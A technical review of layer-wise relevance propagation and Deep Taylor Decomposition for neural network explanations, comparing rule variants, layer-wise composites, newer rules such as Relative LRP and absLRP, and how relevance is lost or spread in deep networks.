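| Rule | Allowed inputs | Search direction v_i | Share in proportion to |
|---|---|---|---|
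| w-squared | any real number | w_ij | w_ij² |
| z-plus | zero or positive | x_i if w_ij > 0, otherwise 0 | x_i w_ij⁺ |
| Bounded | between l_i and h_i | x_i − l_i if w_ij > 0, x_i − h_i if w_ij < 0 | x_i w_ij − l_i w_ij⁺ − h_i w_ij⁻ |

Here w_ij⁻ is the negative part of the weight. The bounded rule can give relevance to the absence of something. Suppose black is −0.5 and white is 1.5. A white pixel with a weight of 1 gets a share proportional to 2. A black pixel with a weight of −1, where white ink would have counted against the digit, gets the same share.

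The extra terms in the bounded rule's denominator resemble epsilon, as Montavon and colleagues point out, but the terms are there to keep every share from becoming negative.

### Repeating the step through many layers

The derivation above explains one layer. To continue downward, the relevance of the lower neurons must have the same form, an output times a positive constant. Samek, Montavon and colleagues show this by taking x_i out of the z-plus rule, which gives R_i = x_i c_i with

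c_i = Σ_j w_ij⁺ · (x_j / Σ_i' x_i' w_i'j⁺) · c_j

The factor c_i is nonnegative but depends on x_i, which appears in the denominator and also affects each x_j. The argument is that this dependence is weak because x_i is only one term among many in these sums. DTD then treats c_i as fixed, builds a new relevance neuron from it and expands again.

The small network is an unfavourable case for the approximation because it has only two inputs, which leaves little dilution, whereas a layer of a large network may have thousands. The factor for x_1 is its relevance of 5 divided by its value of 2, or 2.5. If x_1 rises by 10 percent to 2.2, the factor becomes 2.64, an increase of about 5 percent. Critics dispute whether the assumption and the root points are valid in trained networks, and *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation* (2018) calls DTD an inappropriate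 foundation for LRP.

Montavon and colleagues also tried learning how a neuron's relevance depends on the layer below, instead of assuming it. Their min-max relevance model is a small network that predicts the neuron's relevance from that layer, with a negative bias that depends on the relevances higher up. It has the same structure as the one-layer network, so the same rules apply. However, the extra training would be impractical for every neuron of a large classifier. The version now in use needs no training and relies on the near-constant factor.

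### Where Deep Taylor and LRP coincide

Bach and colleagues had proposed LRP-alpha-beta in 2015. In its simplest form, without biases, it is

R_i = Σ_j (α · z_ij⁺ / Σ_i' z_i'j⁺ − β · z_ij⁻ / Σ_i' z_i'j⁻) · R_j, with α − β = 1

where z_ij⁺ and z_ij⁻ are the positive and negative parts of the contribution. Positive and negative contributions have separate denominators, so they never cancel each other. With alpha 1 and beta 0, the second fraction disappears and the first is the z-plus rule, provided that the inputs are non-negative. Excitation Backprop, a method that another group developed for convolutional networks, uses the same formula.

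With alpha 2 and beta 1, the neuron with contributions 3 and −2.99 sends twice its relevance to the positive input and the negative of its relevance to the other. Inhibitory inputs become visible again, and the amounts stay moderate. But if a neuron has no negative contributions, the fraction for them is 0/0. If the code sets that fraction to zero, the neuron passes on twice the relevance it received. This setting therefore conserves relevance only in neurons with both positive and negative contributions.

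LRP-0 also fits the framework. With the search direction v_i = x_i, all inputs shrink towards zero together, and the shares are proportional to x_i w_ij. Montavon and colleagues list this as one of their derived rules. It agrees with LRP-0 in a network without biases but, unlike LRP-0, gives biases no share of the relevance.

LRP-epsilon corresponds to a reference point that is not a root. Ayyar, Benois-Pineau and Zemmari (2021), in *White Box Methods for Explanations of Convolutional Neural Networks in Image Classification*, place the reference point for LRP-0 at zero and give an expression for LRP-epsilon that lacks one factor, the inputs themselves. With that factor restored, the reference point for an active neuron is

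x̃_i = x_i · ε / (z_j + ε)

The distance from the input to the reference point is then x_i z_j / (z_j + ε). Multiplying it by the derivative w_ij c_j, where c_j = R_j / z_j, gives z_ij / (z_j + ε) · R_j, which is the LRP-epsilon rule. In a neuron without a bias, the zero-order term of the expansion, which is the value of the relevance function at the reference point, is R_j · ε / (z_j + ε). No input receives this term, and it equals the relevance that epsilon absorbs.

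For the neuron with contributions 3 and −2.99 and an epsilon of 0.1, the reference point is 91 percent of the input, and 91 percent of the relevance stays at that point instead of passing to the inputs. A larger epsilon moves the reference point closer to the input and leaves more relevance there. The z-plus rule uses a reference point even closer to this input, but leaves no relevance there because the point is a true root. *A Unified Taylor Framework for Revisiting Attribution Methods* (2020) also rewrites LRP-epsilon as a Taylor expansion, but it drops epsilon as too small to matter and so cannot show this loss.

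All these rules fit one framework, so a Taylor derivation does not distinguish DTD from LRP. The important difference for a user is whether positive and negative contributions cancel in the denominator. They cancel in LRP-0 and LRP-epsilon but not in z-plus or LRP-alpha-beta, and they partly cancel in LRP-gamma.

The literature uses the names inconsistently. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) presents LRP-epsilon and the rule with alpha 1 and beta 0 as the two main LRP rules. *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* (2023), which describes explanation software, uses "deep Taylor decomposition" as another name for the z-plus rule. The broad survey *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Mumuni and Mumuni, 2025) describes LRP and DTD as separate methods.

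### The original experiments

In their first experiments, Montavon and colleagues used images of two handwritten MNIST digits side by side. The network was trained to detect whether one of them was a 0, 1, 2 or 3, with a digit from 4 to 9 as a distractor. The target output was 100 if a digit from 0 to 3 was present and 0 otherwise. The network had one layer of 400 hidden neurons, and training kept all biases at zero or below, as the theory requires.

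Of the four kinds of map compared, those from sensitivity analysis, which uses squared gradients, put considerable relevance on the empty border of the image. Expanding the whole network at a nearby root produced selective but incomplete maps and lost a large fraction of the score. Deep Taylor's w-squared rule gave blurred maps that did not align well with the digits. Its bounded rule also gave blurred maps, but they covered the digits completely and aligned well with them. Plots of total relevance against the network's output confirmed that both Deep Taylor rules conserved the score.

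In a second network, with two nonlinear layers, a Taylor expansion of the whole network gave noisier maps and again lost relevance. Deep Taylor Decomposition gave maps similar to those for the shallow network, with or without a trained relevance model. It conserved relevance approximately with the trained model and fully without it.

The last experiment applied the training-free method to two ImageNet classifiers, CaffeNet and the deeper GoogleNet. It used the bounded rule for the first layer and z-plus for all the others, ignored the normalisation layers and gave positive biases a share of the relevance. Montavon and colleagues show maps for eight photographs from the web. The maps highlight features such as a shark's dorsal fin and the wheels of a motorcycle, and mark both frogs in a picture of two. In a picture of overlapping sheep against a background of the same colour, much of the relevance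 fell on the background.

These results support a limited claim. In the digit networks, exact conservation follows from the algebra and the restriction on biases, so the plots mostly confirm the derivation rather than test it. The comparison shows that DTD is better than a single expansion of the whole network. It provides little evidence about the effect of depth, since the measured networks had only one and two nonlinear layers, and the ImageNet evidence is a handful of pictures that the researchers judged by eye.

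The supplement compares DTD with other LRP settings, including LRP-epsilon. The DTD maps looked similar across networks and datasets without tuning. LRP also produced high-quality maps, but the best parameters changed from case to case. Alpha 2 with beta 1 worked well on CaffeNet, gave overly sparse maps on GoogleNet and produced a large amount of negative relevance on the digits.

The LRP maps, however, were sharper than the DTD maps, put very little relevance on irrelevant parts of the image and were less affected by grid-like artefacts caused by the spacing of the first layer's filters. Montavon and colleagues write of "the superiority of LRP" in these respects and leave the explanation to future work. The main argument for DTD in 2015 was therefore that it worked acceptably everywhere without parameters.

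### Who recommends DTD, and on what evidence

The clearest recommendation comes from a 2017 tutorial by Montavon and colleagues, who advise using the Deep Taylor rules by default because they "exhibit a stable behavior" and have a well-understood theory. All three authors had helped to develop DTD. They recommend designing the network to suit the rules, such as by keeping biases at zero or below during training and preferring sum-pooling to max-pooling. If the maps are too diffuse or negative relevance is needed, they suggest alpha 2 with beta 1, and if that fails too, a wider search over rules. They also mention that LRP-epsilon had worked well for classifying text.

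The tutorial reports that alpha 1 with beta 0 was more stable than alpha 2 with beta 1 on GoogleNet. It also tests continuity, the principle that nearly identical inputs should have nearly identical explanations. One test uses the function max(x_1, x_2), built from ReLUs. Gradient×Input assigns the whole output to the larger input, so the relevance jumps from one input to the other where they are equal. The Deep Taylor rules give each input half the output at that point, and the shares change smoothly on either side. In another test, a handwritten 2 moves across the input image of a convolutional network. The relevance in each quarter of the image varies strongly under the gradient-based methods and fairly smoothly under DTD.

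The max function shows a drawback of this smoothness. For inputs of 2 and 1 the output is 2, and DTD assigns 1.5 to the larger input and 0.5 to the smaller, even though removing the smaller input would leave the output at 2. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* notes a related fault in certain LRP rules, under which an input can receive relevance even if the function never depends on it.

Both continuity tests compare DTD with gradient-based methods, not with LRP-epsilon. Gradient×Input stands in for LRP-0, so the tests are a good argument against using LRP-0 throughout a network. But LRP-epsilon with a sizeable epsilon also removes the jumps, and the tests do not show that z-plus is more stable.

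The tutorial warns that LRP tends to spread relevance over too many neurons in fully connected layers, and advises keeping such layers few. Even a rule that conserves relevance perfectly can spread it so thinly that no part of the input stands out. This problem is different from vanishing relevance, for which the tutorial does not offer DTD as a cure.

In 2016, Samek, Montavon and colleagues described the LRP rule with alpha = 2 and beta = 1 as suitable for a wide range of networks, but concluded that no single LRP rule works equally well for every model and dataset.

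Later work uses DTD for other reasons. In *Unlocking Layer-wise Relevance Propagation for Autoencoders*, Kobayashi, Khasanova and colleagues (2023) wanted to explain why an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it, had reconstructed a particular input badly. LRP had no rule for the reconstruction error, so they derived one by treating the error as a function of the reconstruction and expanding it around its natural root, a perfect copy of the input. For the squared error, the first-order terms vanish at this root, and the second-order terms give each feature its own squared error divided by the number of features. They then used the z-plus rule to propagate this relevance to the lower layers.

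Their example shows that DTD is useful in practice for deriving rules for new kinds of layer. The example does not help in choosing between z-plus and epsilon. In their test on database logs, the alternatives were the raw reconstruction error of each feature and SHAP, which measures how the output changes when features are replaced.

The innsight paper comes closer to the numerical worry, warning that very deep models can produce numerical inconsistencies under both LRP-0 and LRP-epsilon. But it describes the opposite of vanishing, with relevance growing in the lower layers until it strains the precision of the computer's arithmetic. It presents the z-plus rule as a way to show only positive relevance, not as a solution to this problem. Mumuni and Mumuni name other weaknesses of LRP: it needs rules designed for each type of layer, and critics question whether its maps distinguish between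 classes. For the second, they cite contrastive versions of LRP as remedies, which subtract the relevance of the other classes. Their description of DTD does not mention epsilon or vanishing relevance.

The CLEVR-XAI benchmark provides direct evidence for the z-plus rule. It pairs questions with computer-generated scenes and records which objects each question concerns, so researchers can check whether a relevance map highlights the right objects. *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition* (2022) reports that the benchmark's developers found that the z-plus rule did this particularly well. The same study disputes what the result means, because it found that the rule's maps depend very little on the network's last layers.

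The argument that DTD should prevent relevance from vanishing thus rests more on the algebra of the z-plus rule than on experiments comparing that rule with LRP-epsilon in deep networks. Current advice has also moved away from using either rule in every layer. *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, from July 2026, reports that applying different rules to different layers gives maps more faithful to the model than any single rule does.

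## Mixing rules by layer, and removing the division

Most developers of LRP now apply different rules in different layers instead of choosing epsilon or z-plus for the whole network, because each rule's faults do more harm in some layers than in others. Other researchers see the division itself as the problem and have proposed rules that remove or change it.

### LRP-gamma

LRP-gamma comes from the 2019 overview *Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*. It strengthens positive contributions but keeps the negative ones:

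R_i = Σ_j x_i (w_ij + γ w_ij⁺) / Σ_i' x_i' (w_i'j + γ w_i'j⁺) · R_j

The inputs x_i must not be negative, gamma (γ) is zero or greater, and a bias counts as an extra input. With gamma at 0, this is LRP-0. As gamma grows, the terms it multiplies outweigh the others and the rule approaches z-plus, a limit that Binder and colleagues list as a known result. In the small network from the first section, with inputs 2 and 1 and an output of 7, the relevances move between the two limits as follows:

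| Gamma | Relevance of x_1 | Relevance of x_2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (LRP-0) | 8 | −1 |
| 0.25 | 7 | 0 |
| 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Infinite (z-plus) | 5 | 2 |

Every row adds up to 7, but the sign of x_2's relevance depends on gamma. Setting x_2 to zero would raise the output from 7 to 8, so LRP-0 best describes the effect of x_2 here.

The denominator of LRP-gamma equals z_j plus gamma times the sum of the neuron's positive contributions. This added term works like an epsilon that scales with the size of each neuron's inputs. Unlike LRP-epsilon, LRP-gamma adds the same total to the numerators, so the fractions still sum to one and no relevance disappears.

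For an active neuron, the positive fractions add up to less than (1 + γ)/γ, and the negative ones add up to less than 1/γ in magnitude. For γ = 0.25, the limits are 5 and 4. The neuron with contributions 3 and −2.99, which had fractions of 300 and −299 under LRP-0, now has fractions of 4.93 and −3.93. The jump between linear regions also disappears. When x_1 falls from 1.01 to 0.99 in the small network, the relevance of x_2 rises only from 1.89 to 2, instead of from −1 to 2.

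These limits do not hold for a neuron with a negative pre-activation. With contributions of 4 and −5 and a gamma of 0.25, the denominator is 5 − 5 = 0. Hidden ReLU neurons with negative pre-activations have no relevance to pass on, but a negative output score does. A negative value inside a residual network can also have relevance to pass on where a layer's output joins the skip connection before the ReLU. LRP-gamma therefore still needs a small stabilising constant.

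LRP-gamma also fits the Deep Taylor framework. Samek and colleagues obtain it from a search that lowers every input in proportion to its value, and lowers inputs with positive weights faster by a factor of 1 + γ. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020), a review, interprets LRP-gamma as a gradient with a bias towards positive values. It notes that LRP smooths the gradient in a single backward pass, whereas some other methods average over many passes.

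### Which rule goes where

A composite for an image classifier usually has three or four zones:

| Layers | Usual rule | Fault it is meant to cure |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected layers near the output | LRP-0 or LRP-epsilon | Maps that look the same for every class |
| Convolutional layers | LRP-gamma, z-plus or LRP-alpha-beta | Noise from shattered gradients |
| First layer, which receives the pixels | Bounded rule or flat rule | Negative pixel values, or too much fine detail |

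Near the output, negative contributions help to distinguish classes. Kohlbrenner and colleagues found that LRP-alpha-beta, applied to every layer, tends to highlight features that activate neurons in general, whichever class is selected. They also warn that the rule can reverse the sign of the whole map when a score is negative. If the score is −2, for example, z-plus gives every supporting neuron a negative relevance. Under LRP-0, a neuron directly below the output receives its contribution x_i w_ij, which has the right sign whatever the score.

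Noise is the greater concern in the convolutional layers. Samek and colleagues argue that the many stacked nonlinear layers make it hard to identify each pixel's separate positive or negative effect. They consider it more practical to assign relevance to groups of pixels, and favouring positive contributions does this.

The flat rule, an alternative for the first layer, divides a neuron's relevance equally among its inputs. It ignores the pixel values and the weights, so it produces a coarser map. It would be useless in a fully connected layer, where it would give every input the same relevance.

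Montavon's tutorial includes code for a complete VGG-16 composite that uses LRP-0 in the three fully connected layers, LRP-epsilon in the last six convolutional layers, LRP-gamma (gamma = 0.25) in the six before those, and the bounded rule in the first. It also treats max-pooling as average pooling in the backward pass. For a photograph of a castle, the resulting map marks the castle's outline as evidence for "castle" and a traffic sign as evidence against it. A uniform z-plus rule could not show evidence against the class. Zennit includes a ready-made composite, EpsilonPlusFlat, named after its three rules.

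This arrangement is specific to images. *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs* (2019) recommends composites for convolutional networks that process images, but reports that LRP-epsilon with a small epsilon worked well for convolutional networks that process text.

### Composites against uniform rules

Composites were already common in 2020, when Kohlbrenner and colleagues published the first quantitative test of the practice. They acknowledge that it had previously rested on human observation alone.

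They measured the fraction of a map's positive relevance that fell inside the box annotators had drawn around the object. A weighted version multiplies this fraction by the area of the image divided by the area of the box, which gives more credit for finding small objects. Relevance spread evenly over the image has a weighted score of 1.

The first test used CaffeNet and about 10,000 photographs from Pascal VOC, where one picture often contains several classes. The second used the deeper VGG-16 and 50,000 ImageNet photographs, each labelled with one class. The table gives the weighted scores. Alpha is the weight on positive contributions, applied in the convolutional layers for the composites and throughout the network for the uniform rules.

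| Rule | Pascal VOC, CaffeNet | ImageNet, VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|
| Composite, alpha 2, flat first layer | 2.72 | 1.90 |
| Composite, alpha 2 | 2.48 | 1.80 |
| Composite, alpha 1 | 2.66 | 1.70 |
| Composite, alpha 1, flat first layer | 2.60 | 1.70 |
| LRP-0 throughout | 2.13 | 1.35 |
| Alpha 2 throughout | 1.84 | 1.70 |
| Alpha 1 throughout (z-plus) | 1.49 | 1.61 |

The published table labels the score of 1.80 as a uniform rule, but that rule already has its own row, so the score almost certainly belongs to the composite.

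Every composite clearly beat every uniform rule on Pascal VOC, but on ImageNet the advantage was smaller than the paper's summary suggests. With extra weight for small objects, the composites with alpha 1 scored 1.704 and the uniform rule with alpha 2 scored 1.702. Without that weight, these composites placed 69.0 percent of the positive relevance inside the box, slightly less than the 69.9 percent for uniform z-plus. The best composite reached 71.4 percent. Composites therefore helped most when a picture contained several classes or a small object, where a map that ignores the selected class does the most harm.

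LRP-0 was the best uniform rule on CaffeNet but the worst on VGG-16. Kohlbrenner and colleagues attribute the decline to shattered gradients in VGG-16, which by their count has 21 layers to CaffeNet's 13. This explanation is plausible, but the two tests also used different photographs, so they do not isolate the effect of depth.

The score rests on the assumption that a network bases its decision on the object. Kohlbrenner and colleagues checked this by covering either the object or the background, and covering the object lowered the class score more. A map that correctly revealed a reliance on the background would still score badly. The test also doesn't show how a sizeable epsilon would perform. Kohlbrenner and colleagues left LRP-epsilon out of the table because its results were identical to those of LRP-0, which implies that their epsilon was too small to filter anything.

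Later work has mostly adopted composites or tuned them, as the 2022 search over values of gamma did. *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* (2022) tests the composite, with and without the flat rule, on convolutional networks for geoscience, and presents it as a response to the different strengths and weaknesses of LRP-0 and LRP-alpha-beta. Composite maps can still be insensitive to the late convolutional layers, as maps from uniform positive rules can.

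### Is the choice of rules arbitrary?

A composite requires choosing a rule for each layer and values for epsilon, gamma or alpha. *Relative Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, by Eric Nyiri and Olivier Gibaru, criticises LRP-epsilon, LRP-gamma and LRP-alpha-beta mainly because users must adjust the parameters, mix the rules, or both, depending on the dataset.

An example from Kohlbrenner and colleagues supports the objection. For the class "tiger cat", a composite with the flat rule in the three lowest convolutional layers highlights the fur pattern, while one with the flat rule in all convolutional layers marks only the general region of the cat. Kohlbrenner and colleagues consider this a useful way to control the scale of the explanation and cite earlier work that used it to make maps more readable. But both maps explain the same prediction, and someone who chooses the more readable one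 may just be choosing the one that matches their expectations.

Samek and colleagues reply that the rules "no longer appear to be heuristically defined" once Deep Taylor Decomposition links each one to a reference point. LRP-0, LRP-epsilon and LRP-gamma all correspond to reference points with positive components, which suits layers that receive ReLU outputs.

This reply excludes some poor choices, such as using z-plus on pixels that can be negative. It does not determine which of the three rules a given hidden layer should use, or the value of gamma, because all three pass the same test. It also does not cover the composite that scored best, which used the flat rule and LRP-alpha-beta with alpha 2. Samek and colleagues list no Taylor derivation for the flat rule, or for LRP-alpha-beta with any setting except alpha 1 and beta 0, so the support for that composite is experimental. Users can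 still avoid choosing a map by taste if they fix the rules before looking at any maps.

### Relative LRP

Nyiri and Gibaru proposed Relative LRP in January 2025 as a rule with no parameters and no small denominators. In a fully connected layer it is

R_i = Σ_j (x_i w_ij / M_j) · R_j

where M_j is the number of inputs to neuron j. The rule divides by this fixed count instead of by the pre-activation. In other layers, it also multiplies the sum by the fraction of upper neurons that neuron i feeds.

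To show why a new rule was necessary, Nyiri and Gibaru trained a fully connected network with layers of 256, 128 and 10 neurons on handwritten digits, enlarged to 50 by 50 pixels and given uneven grey backgrounds. The network classified 91 percent of the validation images correctly, but the pixels that LRP-0 ranked highest did not represent the digit well. On a pretrained VGG-16, they found the LRP-0 results for two photographs "quite disappointing". They blame small denominators, which amplify the contributions of pixels that matter little.

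This explanation of the failure is incomplete. In a ReLU network, small denominators don't cause this damage when they include the biases, because the neuron's relevance is then equally small. Nyiri and Gibaru's printed formula for LRP-0 omits the biases. A neuron whose contributions add up to 0.01 and whose bias is 1 has an output of 1.01, so it can receive substantial relevance, which the formula then divides by 0.01. The grey background probably also contributed, since grey pixels can receive relevance, unlike black pixels, whose value is zero.

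Relative LRP removes the small denominators, but it no longer conserves relevance. Nyiri and Gibaru say that conservation still holds up to a factor. One can rescale a finished map to sum to the score, but the factor differs from neuron to neuron within the network. Without a bias, neuron j passes on z_j / M_j times the relevance it receives.

In the small network, the first hidden neuron has a pre-activation of 1 and two inputs, so it passes on half of its relevance. The second has a pre-activation of 4 and passes on twice its relevance. The inputs receive 24.5 and 8.75. Rescaled to a total of 7, these become 5.16 and 1.84, compared with 8 and −1 under LRP-0.

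The division in LRP-0 also keeps the map unchanged when weights are rescaled without changing the network's function, a benefit that Relative LRP loses. Suppose we multiply the incoming weights of the first hidden neuron by ten and divide its outgoing weight by ten. The network computes the same function, and the maps from LRP-0, LRP-gamma and z-plus do not change. The Relative LRP map changes from 5.16 and 1.84 to 10.35 and −3.35, so x_2 switches from supporting the output to opposing it. An absolute epsilon causes a similar dependence on scale, but a user can reduce the effect by making epsilon smaller, whereas Relative LRP has no parameter to adjust.

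Skip connections bring the division back. The two branches of a residual block pass through different layers, so Relative LRP produces contributions of different sizes for them, and adding these directly caused visible artefacts in the maps. Nyiri and Gibaru correct this by multiplying each branch's contributions by

(sum of contributions at the end of the branch) / (sum of contributions at its beginning)

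Here "beginning" and "end" refer to the forward direction. The denominator is a sum of positive and negative terms, so it can be close to zero, an exception the paper's abstract acknowledges. The resulting error affects a whole branch, whereas a small denominator in LRP-0 affects the relevance from one neuron.

### How Relative LRP performed

Nyiri and Gibaru tested each method by keeping only the inputs it ranked highest, setting the rest to zero and checking whether the network still recognised the image. On digits, all the methods quickly exceeded 95 percent accuracy, so the test barely separated them. On photographs of cats and dogs, where guessing would give about 50 percent, a classifier built on VGG-16 and given 15 percent of the inputs reached 81 percent accuracy with Relative LRP and at most 62 percent with the other rules.

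They then used 2,000 synthetic images from the 1,000 ImageNet classes. Relative LRP again did best on VGG-16 and the similar VGG-19. LRP-epsilon did worst, with an accuracy of about 2.5 percent when a quarter of the pixels remained.

On ResNet50, a residual network, LRP-epsilon caused numerical overflow unless epsilon exceeded 1, and the maps were poor with epsilon that large. LRP-gamma also gave very bad maps. Nyiri and Gibaru attribute the overflow to repeated division by small values. Their formula for LRP-epsilon makes this more likely because it leaves out the biases and always adds a positive epsilon, which can push a negative denominator towards zero. The overflow is therefore weak evidence against a version of LRP-epsilon that handles the biases and the sign of epsilon correctly.

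The paper says that mixing rules gives the best LRP results on images, but its experiments apply each rival rule to the whole network. They show that Relative LRP can identify sufficient sets of pixels better than several uniform rules, but not that it can replace a composite.

### Relative absolute magnitude propagation

Vukadin, Afrić and colleagues (2024), in *Advancing Attribution-Based Neural Network Explainability through Relative Absolute Magnitude Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, keep the division but combine it with the positive contributions of z-plus:

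R_i = Σ_j (x_i w_ij)⁺ / (|z_j| + ε) · R_j

The absLRP rule divides only the positive contributions by the absolute value of the full pre-activation. In the code, the denominator includes an epsilon of one billionth.

Vukadin and colleagues motivate their rule with a network that has two inputs of 1 and two hidden neurons. The inputs contribute 2 and −1 to the first neuron, and −5 and 6 to the second. Both neurons output 1, and the network adds these outputs. Under z-plus, each neuron passes its relevance of 1 to its only positive input, so the two inputs receive equal shares. Vukadin and colleagues argue that the second input should receive more, because its positive contribution of 6 is three times the first input's 2. Their rule gives the first input 25 percent of the relevance and the second 75 percent.

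Unlike z-plus, the rule accounts for the size of what cancelled, but it still does not account for inhibition. In the example, removing the first input would raise the output from 2 to 6, yet that input receives a positive share. The rule also creates relevance. If the relevance starts at the score of 2, the inputs receive 2 and 6 before any rescaling, a total of 8. The neuron with contributions 3 and −2.99 passes on 300 times the relevance it receives.

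In the hidden layers of a ReLU network, the small denominator still cancels against the neuron's small relevance, as under LRP-0. With non-negative inputs, the result is the input times a gradient computed from positive weights only. This prevents explosions but brings back the jumps between linear regions. When x_1 falls from 1.01 to 0.99 in the small network, its relevance drops from 4.04 to 0.99, whereas under z-plus it drops only from 1.04 to 0.99.

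The paper's stability measurements fit this analysis. They estimate how much a map changes when the image changes slightly, so lower values are better. On VGG-16 with ImageNet photographs, the new rule scored 0.23, z-plus 0.126 and LRP-epsilon 0.341.

Small denominators can also cause problems at the output layer. To make the maps distinguish between classes, Vukadin and colleagues start the backward pass with 1 for the selected class and −1/N for each of the others, where N is the number of classes. These starting values do not shrink with the scores, so dividing them by a small score can produce a large factor. With 1,000 classes, a rival class with a score of 0.001 gets a factor of −1, while a selected class with a score of 10 gets a factor of only 0.1.

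For their main comparison, Vukadin and colleagues devised a measure that multiplies two scores. One checks whether a map responds consistently as they mask parts of an image. The other uses a mosaic of four photographs to check whether the relevance falls on the selected class. Higher is better for both:

| Method on VGG-16, ImageNet | Consistency | Class selection | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| absLRP | 0.396 | 0.676 | 0.272 |
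| Contrastive LRP | 0.300 | 0.407 | 0.120 |
| z-plus | 0.318 | 0.003 | 0.001 |
| LRP-epsilon | 0.117 | 0.022 | 0.001 |

The combined score is an average over images, so it need not equal the product of the other two columns. Most of the gap between absLRP and z-plus comes from class selection, which the contrastive starting values are designed to improve. Contrastive LRP is a fairer comparison because it also contrasts the selected class with the others. absLRP clearly outperformed it on VGG-16, but on ResNet50 the two scored 0.272 and 0.283, and the difference was not statistically significant. This comparison also includes no composite.

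### Rewriting the network

*Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) alters the network and leaves the propagation rule almost unchanged. Its method, SplitLRP, rewrites a network as the difference between two parts whose weights are all non-negative. When a layer's inputs are also non-negative, contributions cannot cancel in the denominator. SplitLRP can therefore use LRP-gamma with gamma at 0 and an epsilon of only one millionth, settings that would give noisy maps in an ordinary deep network.

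Each part produces its own relevance map, and the method can also combine the two. Splitting removes cancellation within individual neurons without discarding the negative weights. But the score is still the difference between the two parts' outputs, so if those outputs are large and nearly cancel, the combined map represents a small score as the difference between two large amounts of relevance.

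## Does relevance vanish in deep networks?

"Vanishing relevance" can refer to four problems. Total relevance can shrink from layer to layer because epsilon and the biases absorb part of it. Individual values can shrink while the total stays the same, because a wide layer divides it among more neurons. Large positive and negative relevances can build up and cancel, leaving a small total. A relevance map can also stop depending on the class it should explain, whatever happens to the total.

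To find out what is happening to the amount of relevance, a user can add up the relevances in each layer twice, once with their signs and once without:

| Problem | Sum with signs | Sum of absolute values |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption by epsilon or biases | Usually falls | Usually falls |
| Spreading over more neurons | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Growth with cancellation | Unchanged | Rises |

### What the biases absorb

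Relevance can leak away even when epsilon is zero. If the denominator includes the bias but only the real inputs receive shares, Bach and colleagues show that neuron j passes on

Σ_i R_i←j = R_j · (1 − b_j / z_j)

An active neuron with a pre-activation of 1 passes on 80 percent of its relevance if its bias is 0.2 and 120 percent if its bias is −0.2, so biases can add relevance as well as absorb it. Bach and colleagues describe LRP-alpha-beta as a way to stabilise the division without leaking relevance, but their conservation formula for that rule also contains bias terms, so the rule avoids only the loss to epsilon.

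They suggest that, if necessary, the bias's share can go to the inputs. This restores the sum, but it credits the inputs with a constant that doesn't depend on them. In *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs*, the share stays with the bias and goes no further, because no lower layer feeds the bias. Whether this counts as a loss depends partly on how relevance is counted. For example, if a network gives a nonzero score to an image whose pixels are all zero, the biases account for the whole score.

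In language models too, if the total relevance falls short of the output score, the rest may have been assigned to something the user did not count. *Attribution-Guided Continual Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) assigns relevance to the weights as well as to the inputs and biases, and uses it to guide further training. The three shares add up to the relevance of the output, so the inputs alone can receive less than the full amount. *Revisiting LRP* (2025) proves that in transformers that add a position vector to each token's vector, conservation fails if one ignores the relevance of the position vectors.

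### How small losses compound

Without biases, a neuron under LRP-epsilon passes on the fraction |z| / (|z| + ε) of its relevance. If the ratio ε / |z| is the same at every neuron, the remaining share of the score depends on the depth as follows:

| ε / \|z\| | 16 layers | 50 layers | 100 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 98% | 95% | 90% |
| 0.01 | 85% | 61% | 37% |
| 0.1 | 22% | 0.9% | 0.007% |

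An epsilon of one billionth would have no visible effect at any of these depths unless the pre-activations were also tiny. Large epsilons are rarely used throughout a network. In the VGG-16 composite from Montavon's tutorial, six layers use an epsilon of 0.25 times the root mean square of the pre-activations. If every neuron in those layers had a pre-activation equal to the root mean square, 26 percent of the relevance would get through.

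Total relevance may fall by a smaller fraction than a typical neuron's relevance does, because the neurons that lose the largest fraction often have little relevance to begin with. In the earlier two-neuron example, an epsilon of 0.1 removed 91 percent of the nearly cancelled neuron's relevance, but total relevance fell only from 2.01 to 1.91.

Negative relevance also makes the total harder to interpret. Suppose two neurons have relevances of 5 and −3, and epsilon absorbs half of the negative one. The total then rises from 2 to 3.5, even though some relevance has been lost. A total close to the score therefore doesn't prove that epsilon absorbed little relevance.

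### Uniform and unequal losses

Normalising a relevance map by its largest absolute value undoes any uniform loss, even one that leaves every input with only 0.007 percent of its relevance, so the harm comes from losses that differ between paths.

In a ReLU network without biases, the relevance of an input under LRP-epsilon is a sum over all the paths from that input to the output. Each path contributes the input times the weights along the path, multiplied by z_j / (z_j + ε) for every neuron it passes through. Paths through weakly active neurons lose more relevance, and both the losses and the differences between paths compound with each layer.

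Depth makes epsilon a much stronger filter, even when only the relative sizes of the relevances matter. For example, two inputs may have paths that would contribute equally under LRP-0. If ε / |z| is 0.01 along one path and 0.02 along the other, they keep 37 and 14 percent of their relevance after 100 layers, so the first input appears 2.7 times as important. If the ratios are 0.01 and 0.1, it appears about 5,000 times as important, and the second input is invisible in the heatmap. After 16 layers, the same pairs of ratios would make the first input appear only 1.2 and 3.9 times as important, respectively.

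Some applications do depend on the absolute size of the relevances. In *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time*, Allouche and Keshet (2026) use LRP while a language model is answering questions about images or sounds. At each step they adjust the model's internal values to shift relevance towards the tokens that represent the image or sound. Their objective divides the relevances by 0.1 and puts them through a softmax, whose output depends on the differences between its inputs. Two tokens with relevances of 0.3 and 0.1 get softmax weights in a ratio of 7.4 to 1. If both relevances were ten times smaller, the ratio would be only 1.2 to 1, and the objective would barely distinguish between the tokens.

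### Small values without any loss

The average relevance per neuron depends on the number of neurons in the layer, not on the layer's distance from the output. Suppose VGG-16 assigns a class a score of 10 and the rule conserves it exactly. In a fully connected layer of 4,096 neurons, the average relevance is 0.0024. In the first convolutional layer, which has about 3.2 million neurons, it is 0.000003, and at the 150,528 input values it rises to 0.00007. Small averages cause no trouble for a heatmap as long as some inputs receive much more relevance than others.

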